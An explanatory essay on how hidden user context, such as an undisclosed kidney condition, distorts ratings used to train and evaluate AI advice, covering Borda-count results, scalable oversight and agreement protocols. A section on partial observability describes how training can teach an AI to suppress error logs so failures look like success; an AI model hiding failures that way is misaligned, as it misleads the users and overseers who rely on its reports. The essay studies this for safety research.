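# Judging AI advice when the user knows the situation and the model knows the field

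## What the user knows, what the expert knows, and who rates the answers

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT about their own health, money, work and relationships. The companies that build these systems train and test them using ratings of their answers, some by people and some by other AI models. Rating an answer to a personal question takes two kinds of knowledge. *Context* means the facts about a person's situation, aims and constraints that affect whether an answer is good for that person. *Domain expertise* means general knowledge of a field, such as medicine or law, that helps a rater judge whether an answer is correct and safe. The person who asked usually has the context but little domain expertise. A doctor or lawyer rating the answer has the expertise but can learn little of the context from the answer's text.

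Suppose a person with chronic kidney disease has a headache and asks a chatbot, "Which painkiller should I take?" They don't mention their kidney disease because it seems unrelated to the headache. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, with food, at the dose on the packet.

That advice is ordinary for most people but bad for this person. Ibuprofen is an NSAID (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug), and the National Kidney Foundation, in *Watch out for Your Kidneys When You Use Medicines for Pain* (2014), tells people with low kidney function to avoid NSAIDs unless a doctor recommends them. It describes acetaminophen (sold in Britain as paracetamol) as safer for occasional use.

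The user knows about the kidney disease, what else they take each morning, how often the headaches come and which packets are already in the cupboard. They may well not know that any of this affects the choice of drug. In a survey by Kidney Care UK, a patient charity, around three quarters of people with chronic kidney disease had been unaware before their diagnosis that NSAIDs could harm kidney function in high doses or over a long time. Patients don't always learn this at diagnosis either. The charity also found that 40% of people had no opportunity to discuss their diagnosis with a health professional, and it quotes one patient who learned about NSAIDs only after a kidney transplant. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, similarly attributes the lack of detail in first messages to patients not always knowing which information is important. One user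 in that analysis asked how to lower a lab value, and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not actionable.

A doctor who reads only the question and the answer knows that NSAIDs are risky for damaged kidneys, but not that this person's kidneys are damaged. The doctor can still consider how likely that is. The CDC (2026), the US public health agency, estimates that 14% of American adults have chronic kidney disease, so a careful doctor might mark down any answer that recommends ibuprofen without a warning. Expertise helps here because the doctor knows which missing facts would change the verdict, even without knowing whether they are true. But according to the same CDC figures, 87% of adults with the disease did not know they had it, so most could not supply the decisive fact if asked. The person in this example can, but in general a user's context includes only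 what they know about their situation, and some of the truth will be missing.

The model has learned more pharmacology than the user and quite possibly more than the doctor. It receives the typed question and, if the product keeps a memory, whatever the user disclosed in earlier chats. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) use almost the same example in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, where a patient asks what to take for a headache and gives no medical history. They point out that rewording such a query does not help, and neither does connecting the model to a medical database, because the database does not contain a history the user never gave.

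Abbasian and colleagues also measured how much the missing facts reduced accuracy. On 1,034 diagnosis cases with some of the symptoms held back, five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the exact diagnosis first at most 11.0% of the time when they answered without asking any questions. When a separate program first asked the patient a few targeted questions, they did so 57.7% to 71.1% of the time. The researchers built these cases so that the visible symptoms were not enough to determine the diagnosis, which makes the gap about as large as it could be. Even without questions, the models usually found the right broad category of illness. How much a missing fact matters also varies a good deal from one question to the next. On another task, judging whether a food was safe for a patient with an undisclosed condition, questions raised accuracy over direct answering by only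 0.8 to 10.5 percentage points.

An answer can also state its own conditions, such as "take acetaminophen, and avoid ibuprofen if you have kidney disease." That may be enough for a headache. But the National Kidney Foundation gives the same warning about NSAIDs to people with heart disease or high blood pressure, and Kidney Care UK notes an exception to the kidney disease warning: NSAIDs may be safe for people on dialysis who produce no urine, though still risky over a long period. Abbasian and colleagues worry that lists of plausible answers with several caveats overwhelm or confuse patients.

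*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is a well-known source in economics for the idea that ordinary people know things experts don't. Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he distinguished this from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. He argued that nearly everyone has some knowledge of this kind that others lack, and that others can use it only if they leave the decision to that person or make it with that person's active cooperation. The "man on the spot" also needs information from beyond his surroundings, which he gets in condensed form from market prices. Whoever rates the chatbot's answer has nothing like prices from which to learn what the patient knows.

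### How ratings shape a model

Developers mostly collect comparisons. A rater reads a question and two answers and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers do this because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the winning answer only has to be better than the other one. If one answer recommends ibuprofen and the other recommends naproxen, which is also an NSAID, the rater will pick a winner even though both drugs are wrong for the kidney patient.

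From many such comparisons developers train a *reward model*, whose scores they then use to train the chatbot. The reward model takes a question x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). A standard formula ties these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one leads by 2 points, the probability that the rater prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded choices. During fine-tuning, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scores well. No person needs to read those answers. The text of the conversation, x, doesn't mention the kidney disease. If a rater happened to know about it and chose accordingly,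 the training data would include the choice but not the reason for it. Researchers call this missing information *hidden context*.

Much therefore depends on the *rater pool*, the people whose judgments are used to train or evaluate the model. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can seldom check who was in the pool. Users also contribute by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and, when occasionally asked, choosing between two replies, but some companies use these clicks only to compare models, not to train them.

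Lambert also lists as an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the answers. The worry is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. Flattery aimed at the user has less effect on the ratings if someone else gives them, but that person doesn't know the user's circumstances, such as the health of their kidneys. For personal advice, then, using a separate rater reduces one fault in the data but introduces another, and it isn't clear in advance which is worse.

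Testing a finished model often involves a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, sometimes with points attached. A rubric for the painkiller question might give points for naming a suitable drug, stating the maximum dose and warning about kidney disease. Either a person or a *model judge*, a language model that rates answers, can apply it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model judge score the same answers first without a description of the user (*context-blind* rating) and then with one (*context-aware* rating). A fixed rubric without such a description scores each response against what Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, call "an implicit average user", and the average user has working kidneys.

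### Four kinds of rater

A rater may know the user's situation, the field, both, or neither. The table shows how each of these four kinds of rater might judge the ibuprofen answer.

| | Has domain expertise | Lacks domain expertise |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the context** | **Professional who knows the case.** Rejects the answer: wrong drug for this patient. | **Context holder.** Knows about the kidney disease, may not connect it with the drug. Might approve because ibuprofen has worked before. |
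| **Lacks the context** | **Professional who sees only the text.** Accepts the answer as standard advice, or marks it down for the missing warning. | **Outside lay rater.** Has no grounds for doubt. Goes by clarity, tone and general plausibility. |

The professional who knows the case has the most information to work with. KDIGO (2024), the international body that writes guidelines for kidney care, advises clinicians to weigh benefits against harms before prescribing drugs that are toxic to the kidney, because people with kidney disease may be more susceptible to them. It also advises clinicians to review and limit over-the-counter medicines that may harm these patients, and to consider kidney function when dosing any drug that the kidneys clear. To follow this advice, a clinician needs the patient's record or a conversation with the patient.

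The *context holder* is the user, judging an answer to their own question. The *outside lay rater* is a non-expert paid to judge answers to other people's questions without having their context. Reports often call both "lay", which hides the difference. Many studies of lay judgment use outside lay raters. Their results show what people think of advice meant for somebody else, which is weak evidence of how a patient would judge advice about their own kidneys. Studies of context holders came late. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reported no known earlier study in which lay people used working AI systems, rather than simulated ones, for their own health problems.

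A study's conclusions also depend on which ratings it compares. In several experiments, outside lay raters disagree with doctors who see only the text. Neither group has the patient's context, so the disagreement comes mostly from expertise. Showing a doctor the patient's history and asking for a second rating isolates the effect of context. A disagreement between the patient and a text-only doctor is harder to interpret. The patient may have missed a medical error, or the doctor may have missed a fact about the patient, and the two ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

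People also don't fit neatly into these cells. Someone who has lived with kidney disease for twenty years has learned a fair amount of nephrology, and a doctor with a one-paragraph profile of the patient has only some of the context. A model judge that reads only the conversation is in roughly the same position as a professional who reads only the text, and a profile gives it whatever additional context the profile contains.

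### Why the expert's verdict is not enough

Research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, usually starts from a different setup. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The aim is to find methods that let the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments without that group's help. Cotra's leading example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model of the time, had absorbed a great deal of medical knowledge, but by default it tended to imitate a random internet user.

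Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal into a full experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts work with the model, using the technique being tested, until they are convinced that it performs the task well. Experts take part only at the end, when they evaluate the result to provide a reference, the "upper bound" on the quality of supervision.

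In the first experiment of this kind, Bowman and colleagues used an answer key instead of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each task had only four participants after the researchers set aside one unusually strong performer from each group.

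An answer key can do that job because an exam question has the same right answer whoever asks it, whereas the right answer to the painkiller question depends on who is asking. A doctor at the top of the sandwich who sees only the text may well approve the ibuprofen answer. A method that taught lay people to match the doctor's verdicts perfectly would then teach them the doctor's mistake, and the experiment would record a success. Personal advice also differs from the story-reading task, where the model had the particulars and the humans lacked them. In personal advice, only the human at the bottom of the sandwich has them.

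Strictly speaking, sandwiching excludes this situation rather than getting it wrong. Bowman and colleagues define their experts as people with all the skills or knowledge they need to oversee the task, and for the painkiller question, only the professional who knows the case fits that definition. One sceptical commenter on Cotra's post thought medical advice too easy a test because people hardly disagree about the standards for judging it. That may be true, but every doctor can agree that kidney patients should avoid ibuprofen and still approve the answer, because nobody told them this was a kidney patient.

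Another commenter on the post gave an example closer to the problem, in which a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what they want but knows little law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter expected that the true expert here, a business owner who is also an expert in contracts, would usually write a much better contract than the other two could together. The commenter added that people have faced this sort of problem for centuries without finding a good solution in practice.

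## What a reward model learns from raters who cannot see the user's situation

Suppose a developer replaced outside raters with users, who rated the answers to their own questions. Users with kidney disease who knew about the risk would vote against ibuprofen, and most other users would vote for it. The reward model would receive the votes but not the users' medical histories. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which answer scores higher in such cases in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

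They write the value of an answer as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, which they define broadly. It can be the rater's health or income, the instructions the rater was following, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. Given z, the rater picks the answer with the higher u(a, z), and a tie counts as half a win for each. Because z varies from one rating to the next, the same two answers can get different verdicts. The data contain only p(a, b), the share of comparisons in which a beats b. Training has to turn these shares into a score û(a) that depends only on the answer.

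Their theorem is that standard training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins:

BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over every answer b in the set, counting p(a, a) as ½

The learned score û(a) is higher than û(b) exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

This is because training under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for predicted choices, adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so an answer with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this matching condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

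### The painkiller example in numbers

Let drug A be ibuprofen and drug B acetaminophen. The values below are invented, but they reflect the real pattern, in which A is slightly better for most people and very bad for a few.

| | 80% of users, healthy kidneys | 20% of users, kidney disease | Mean value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 2 | −100 | −18.4 | 80% |
| **Drug B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

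The mean for A is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−100) = −18.4. If everyone votes for what is better for them, A still wins 80% of comparisons. Its Borda count is 0.65 against 0.35 for B, and its learned score is about 1.39 points higher, the gap at which the formula predicts an 80% win rate. A chatbot trained on these scores would shift towards recommending A.

If the −100 were −1 instead, the mean for A would be 1.4 and A would be the better recommendation on average, yet every vote would stay the same. The break-even point is −3, and the comparisons don't show which side of it the true value lies on. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no algorithm can always recover the order of the mean values. In their proof, one option is always worth 0. The other is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability in one version, and 1 or −3 with equal probability in another.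 Both versions produce a 50–50 vote, but the second option's mean is 1 in the first version and −1 in the second.

A cautious answer can lose too. Suppose answer C recommends A but tells people with kidney disease to take B, and the extra reading lowers its value to everyone by 0.1. C is then worth 1.9 to healthy users and 0.9 to kidney patients, a mean of 1.7, which is the best of the three. But healthy users slightly prefer A to C, so A also beats C in 80% of comparisons. The Borda counts are 0.7 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.3 for B. The majority's slight annoyance outweighs the minority's protection because each person's vote counts the same, however much is at stake for them.

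Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count replaces each person's values with their ranks. For a kidney patient, the −100 becomes "last place", as would −1. Their own example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the money.

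They don't claim that the mean is always the better rule. Using ranks also stops a small group with extreme preferences from dictating the result, which can be good when the issue is taste or politics. That defence seems weak for medical harm, where the −100 represents kidney damage.

### When the scores do match the mean

The problem disappears in some cases. An answer's value to a particular person can differ from its mean value across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if these differences are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer, the learned scores rank the answers in the same order as their means. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting these conditions, because a tired rater is about as likely to misjudge one answer as another.

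With kidney disease, the distribution of these differences depends on the answer. For drug A, the differences are +20.4 for healthy users and −81.6 for kidney patients, while for drug B they are zero for everyone. They are also not independent across answers, because a person for whom ibuprofen is dangerous will probably be at risk from naproxen too.

Borda count can misrank two options even when the majority is right about every pair. In another of their examples, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The majority prefers the option with the higher mean in every pair. Yet b gets a higher Borda count than a (0.60 against 0.57) because 90% of people prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to c. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers were in the comparison set.

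This assumes that people always pick what is better for them. Real choices are noisier, and the noise carries some information about how much people care. Suppose healthy users, for whom the two drugs differ by a single point, pick A only 60% of the time, while kidney patients still almost never pick it. A then wins only 48% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study raters like these, who have different values and choose more consistently when the difference between options is larger. They measure the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value that training delivers. For standard training, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply raters respond to differences in value. If each user gives one comparison, even the best possible method can only roughly halve that rate.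 So training can lose more value when people pick the better option more reliably, because a reliable choice looks the same whether the gap is small or large.

One response is to ask raters how much the difference between two answers matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous misinformation, so the two improvements look equally important in the data. They asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs, which took an estimated 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. But the amounts were hypothetical, and the labellers were rating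 answers to other people's questions. A labeller with healthy kidneys who doesn't know that the patient has kidney problems has no reason to put a high price on avoiding ibuprofen.

### How far this describes real raters

The Borda theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note, and a real reward model scores every answer with the same network. Halpern and colleagues describe how linking scores this way can lead a simple reward model to rank one answer below another even though every rater preferred the first. Borda count is therefore a guide to the direction of the error but does not predict actual scores. The impossibility result is more robust, since a smaller dataset can't contain information that an unlimited one lacks.

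Developers also often ask several people about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority. In the painkiller example, the 20% who object to drug A would then have almost no effect on the training data.

Two further assumptions matter more for personal advice. The first is that the hidden context is distributed the same way among raters as among users. If a paid rater pool contains few people with kidney disease, or if its members rate strangers' questions, votes against drug A may be far fewer than 20%. The second is that people know what is good for them. If three quarters of the kidney patients voted for drug A because they didn't know the risk, it would win 95% of comparisons. Letting users rate the answers they receive supplies the missing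 context only to the extent that they understand what it implies.

### When every rater is a doctor

Doctors do understand the implications, so suppose they replace the users as raters but see only the text. The result then depends on which user they imagine.

If every doctor imagines a typical patient with healthy kidneys, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, so A wins every comparison. Any finite gap between two scores predicts a win rate below 100%, so training would keep pushing the scores apart unless large values were penalized, as they are in Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis. Each doctor has given the right answer for the patient they imagined. But the data no longer include the kidney patients' objections, so the 80–20 split has become unanimous agreement on A, which is the wrong drug for a fifth of the users.

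If every doctor instead considers the whole range of people who might be asking, they will compare −18.4 with 1 and choose B every time. The doctors have to do this weighing before they vote, because the votes don't record how bad the harm is. Being able to do it is an advantage of expertise, but it depends on the doctors having a fair idea of who uses the chatbot.

It still doesn't give everyone the best answer, because recommending B to everybody has a mean value of 1, while giving each person the right drug would average 1.8. No single score for "take A" can achieve that average, since the score needs to be high for one user and very low for another. The reward model would need the user's kidney status as input. The conditional answer C averages 1.7, provided the doctors think to reward it and the user knows which condition applies.

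A real pool would probably contain both kinds of doctor. If 60% pictured the typical patient and 40% considered the range, A would win 60% of the comparisons and get the higher score. The 60% would reflect how the doctors read their instructions, so it would stay the same even if kidney disease were twice as common.

### Looking for hidden context in disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose *distributional preference learning* (DPL), a way to detect hidden context. A DPL model gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score.

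In the simpler version, the model outputs two numbers for an answer: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely its value varies. To predict a comparison, one imagines drawing a value at random from each answer's distribution and asks how often the draw for a exceeds the draw for b:

P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters disagree about an answer in a way that a single score cannot explain, a larger σ can improve the fit. A second version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. In both versions the spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it doesn't necessarily shrink with more data.

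The statistic r² summarises a dataset by dividing the variance of the means across answers by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each answer's distribution. An r² near 1 indicates that the text accounts for almost all the variation in value, and a lower r² suggests that something outside the text affects it.

The researchers first tried DPL on artificial data, where the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while a hidden coin flip made any option from 0.8 upwards worth either double its number or nothing. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the options affected by the coin flip. Ordinary training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count.

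The researchers then turned to a dataset published by Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Combining the two parts without labeling them made the rater's goal a hidden context. The harmlessness part contained mostly provocative prompts, so at first the reward model could infer the goal from the wording. They therefore had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel half the data by the opposite goal. The wording of a request for personal advice must also reveal the user's situation to varying degrees. Someone who asks which foods to eat on dialysis reveals a good deal about their kidneys, while someone who asks about a headache does not.

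With the simpler version of DPL, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The ten-value version gave lower figures (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) but the same pattern. The drop for the combined data shows that DPL can detect a large hidden factor. The difference between versions also shows that r² has no fixed scale, so a developer who got 0.6 from a new dataset would need something to compare it with.

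The spread can also make training more cautious. The researchers took "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The ten-value DPL model did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers compared answers by their mean scores. When they used the 1st percentile of each answer's distribution instead, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on harmless prompts stayed at 66.2%. For the simpler version, the same change cut the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. In the painkiller example, this caution might favour B if the model had learned that the value of A varies widely.

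It might not learn that. With only two drugs and an 80% win rate, the formula fixes only the ratio inside Φ, at about 0.84. A small difference in means with a small spread fits as well as a large difference with a large spread, and the spread could belong to either drug. The model needs comparisons with other answers to determine which. The simpler version must also give A the higher mean, even though A's true mean is far lower, because Φ exceeds 50% only when μ for A is larger. Since DPL learns from the same votes as an ordinary reward model, it can't distinguish a harm of −100 from one of −1.

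Disagreements between ordinary raters were much harder to detect than the planted one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers, and found clear disagreement over which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. It also tested whether reward models could tell these pairs from those on which people agreed, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below chance. Models trained with the simpler DPL method scored 0.549 and 0.573, but were worse than ordinary reward models at predicting which answer people preferred. Changing the method to use ties and the strength of preferences raised the detection scores to 0.615 and 0.582. A model that predicted the full spread of ratings reached 0.648 on the one dataset where the researchers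 could train it.

Even a perfect detector of disagreement would show only that raters disagree, not why. In the two samples of disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, 38% and 44% involved differences over length, and 20% and 32% involved formatting. About a fifth involved an ambiguous or incomplete request. A developer who reviewed every answer with a wide spread of scores would therefore find many disagreements about style mixed in with those caused by missing medical facts. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people read the flagged answers partly for this reason. But if every rater is a doctor imagining the same typical patient, there is no disagreement to flag, so the review would miss the kidney patients.

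Linking several choices by the same rater could reveal more. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but that two per person are enough to identify the different types of rater under fairly mild conditions. Someone who rejects both ibuprofen and naproxen may have a disease that makes both unsuitable, which two anonymous votes would not suggest. The two rejections don't identify the disease, and they can be linked only if the dataset records which ratings came from the same person.

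### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far the rater has had information that the reward model lacks. But the rater can also lack information. A chatbot may search the web, read files or run software before it replies, and the rater may see only the reply. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards in that situation.

In their model, the AI knows the full sequence of events and the rater sees only some evidence of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges by the expected value under that belief. Training then favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

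- *Deceptive inflation* means that the AI's behaviour looks better to the rater while increasing how much the rater, on average, overestimates it.
- *Overjustification* means that the AI's behaviour reduces how much the rater underestimates it, but at a real cost, so that the outcome is worse.

They prove that at least one of these must occur if the evidence follows predictably from events and training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't. Neither requires an intention to deceive.

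The main example is an AI that installs two pieces of software. Installing the first is worth 1 point to the user. The AI can then stop or attempt the second, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping early. Hiding a failure subtracts one more point.

If the second installation works half the time, attempting it openly is worth 3.5 points on average, and attempting it with errors suppressed is worth 3. But if a rater who sees no message about the second program thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped or hid a failure, the suppressed version appears to be worth 4.5. Training therefore teaches the AI to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The open version would look better only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure of a hidden failure.

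Suspicious raters cause a different problem. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after the first program and collect 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4, which is worse than the −2.5 for a visible attempt that usually fails. The AI therefore learns overjustification, which here means making a bad attempt in full view to show that it isn't hiding one.

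For an advice chatbot, the equivalent might be a reply that doesn't mention that a search for drug interactions failed, so the user assumes the search found none. The kidney example fits less closely, because Lang and colleagues assume that the AI has the information the rater lacks, and in that example the chatbot lacks it too. Their result applies better to products that can read a user's records or remember earlier chats, if raters cannot see those records or chats.

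Lang and colleagues also assume a single rater who calculates expected values over complete sequences of events. They acknowledge that real people don't do this, and expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the AI behaves would not be misled on average, but no rater has that knowledge. If the developer knows what the rater believes, training can account for those beliefs. In four small simulations, this produced the best behaviour three times, but one of those successes was luck because the feedback did not fully determine what the simulated rater wanted.

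A simpler fix is to give the reward model only the information the rater saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains that the reward model then predicts the rater's judgment from the same evidence the rater had. This fix can't supply a fact that both the rater and the reward model lack, such as the headache patient's kidney disease.

The rating may also come too early. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes Lang and colleagues' problem from one in which the user sees the whole interaction but mispredicts its consequences, because the benefit or harm depends on what they do next. For example, a user might read the whole ibuprofen answer and click thumbs-up before taking the tablets.

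## When two partly informed parties can pool what they know

So far each rater has judged alone, and the votes have not revealed what the raters knew. Suppose instead that the user and the model could compare estimates before settling on an answer. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same beliefs and then see different evidence, their estimates of an event's probability must be equal once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This suggests that people with different facts could pool them just by announcing estimates and revising until they agree.

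Users and language models don't start from the same beliefs, and neither can revise them perfectly. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) work out how much of the result still holds under weaker assumptions. Their example is a doctor who uses a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

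### Taking turns until the estimates meet

In the protocol, each day brings a new case with an unknown outcome, such as whether a drug will suit a patient. The model sees some facts about the case and the human sees others. The model estimates the outcome, the human replies with another estimate, and they alternate until the last two estimates differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε. Both then learn the true outcome.

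The main requirement is *conversation calibration*. On the days when the model said 50% and the human replied 70%, the drug must suit the patient 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the model's replies to the human. This is much weaker than requiring perfect rationality, because an estimate has to be right on average only given the last two numbers, not everything said earlier. Collina and colleagues give a method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets the requirement, whoever it talks to. They have to assume that the human meets it too.

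The conversation ends because every large disagreement improves the estimates. If 70% is the correct figure for those days, replacing 50% with 70% lowers the average squared error by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. In general, a reply that moves the estimate by more than ε lowers the error by more than ε². The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the number of large disagreements is limited. Collina and colleagues prove that, over enough days, the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final estimates are more accurate than either party's opening estimates, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

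With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and δ at 10%, the limit is 1,000 rounds. That is the worst case, but few people with a headache would complete even a small fraction of those rounds. In another version, the parties name only the action they think best, such as a treatment, and the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same settings.

Two parties can improve on their opening estimates and still leave much of what they know unused. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore set a higher standard, based on predictors that see both parties' facts at once. They ask when a conversation does as well, over many cases, as the best predictor in a chosen class, for example all linear formulas, which multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add the results.

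Each party has to use its own facts well enough that, for any group of days with the same last two estimates, no formula based on those facts alone would have done better. The facts must also satisfy a *weak-learning condition*. Whenever some predictor that uses both parties' facts beats a constant guess, some predictor that uses only one party's facts must also beat it, if only slightly.

This is enough because once neither party can improve the estimate from its own facts, a predictor with both sets of facts cannot improve it either. If it could, the weak-learning condition implies that one of the parties could too. Linear formulas always satisfy the condition, because if a weighted sum of all the facts helps to predict the outcome, at least one party's share of the sum must help. Two parties can therefore match the best linear formula on their combined facts without showing each other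 the facts themselves.

The two parties do need to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues prove that, even when linear formulas give the best possible predictions, there are cases where no way of combining the two opening estimates is good enough. Suppose a user's home blood pressure monitor reads 150, and an expert knows that this brand reads 10 too high. Before hearing the reading, the expert can offer only a typical blood pressure, and would offer the same figure if the brand read 10 too low, so the opening estimate leaves out the one useful thing the expert knows. After the user reports 150, the expert can correct it to 140.

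A developer who collects a thumbs-up from the user and a separate score from a doctor has each rater's first estimate but not their response to the other's. If neither rater saw the other's judgment, the data may lack a correction like the expert's, however the developer weights the two ratings.

### Agreeing at once and learning nothing

Conversation does not always help. Suppose a user is either type A or type B, and a treatment works for only one type. The user knows their own type, and the expert knows which type the treatment works for. All four combinations are equally likely.

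| | Treatment suits type A | Treatment suits type B |
|---|---|---|
| **User is type A** | Works | Fails |
| **User is type B** | Fails | Works |

The user knows the row, the expert knows the column, and each puts the treatment's chance of success at 50%. They agree at once, so the protocol stops before either has learned anything. Both are perfectly calibrated, since the treatment works half the time. If the user had said "I'm type A", the expert could have given the right answer with certainty.

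Collina and colleagues give a simpler version of the same example, using two random bits, and note that economists have known since 1982 that people can reach agreement without pooling their information. The weak-learning condition fails here because a predictor with both facts is always right, while a predictor with only one does no better than a constant guess. Their guarantee for linear formulas still holds, but it doesn't help here, since the best linear formula also gives 50% every time.

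For perfectly rational parties, the example works only if the odds are exactly even. Suppose 60% of users are type A and everyone knows it. An expert who knows that the treatment suits type A says 60%, and otherwise says 40%. The user can work out from that number which type the treatment suits, and answer 100% or 0%. But this requires the user to know how the expert arrived at the number, and the conversation to continue until the user answers. With a tolerance of 10 points, it could stop earlier, because 50% and 60% already count as agreement.

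When the parties tell each other only which action they propose, agreement can be worse still. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In the two-person case, each person holds a random digit from 0 to 9, and together they must name the last digit of the sum. A correct answer earns almost 1 point, and a correct answer of 0 earns slightly more. Knowing only their own digit, each person considers every answer equally likely, so both propose 0 immediately and never have a reason to change. They are right 10% of the time, but would be right every time if one told the other their digit.

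Parties can also agree, keep talking and then disagree again. Bedaywi and colleagues show that reaching an agreement that is sure to last can take far more communication than having each party state everything it has seen.

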